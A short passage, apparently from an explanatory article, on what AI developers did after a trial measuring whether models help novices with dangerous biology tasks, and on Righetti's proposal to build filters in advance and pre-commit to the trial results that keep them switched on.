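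It is much less clear what developers did with the result. Righetti's account describes no change in any company's safeguards or release plans, and no other published account appears to link such a change to the trial. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind knew about the trial, because their staff helped design and run it. They may have used the findings without saying so.

Righetti wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because filters for dangerous biology questions can take months to develop. He also recommends deciding in advance which results would trigger their use. For example, a developer could announce that it will keep its strictest filters on unless a trial rules out a doubling of novices' success. Active Site's trial did not rule that out, so the filters would have stayed on under this rule.
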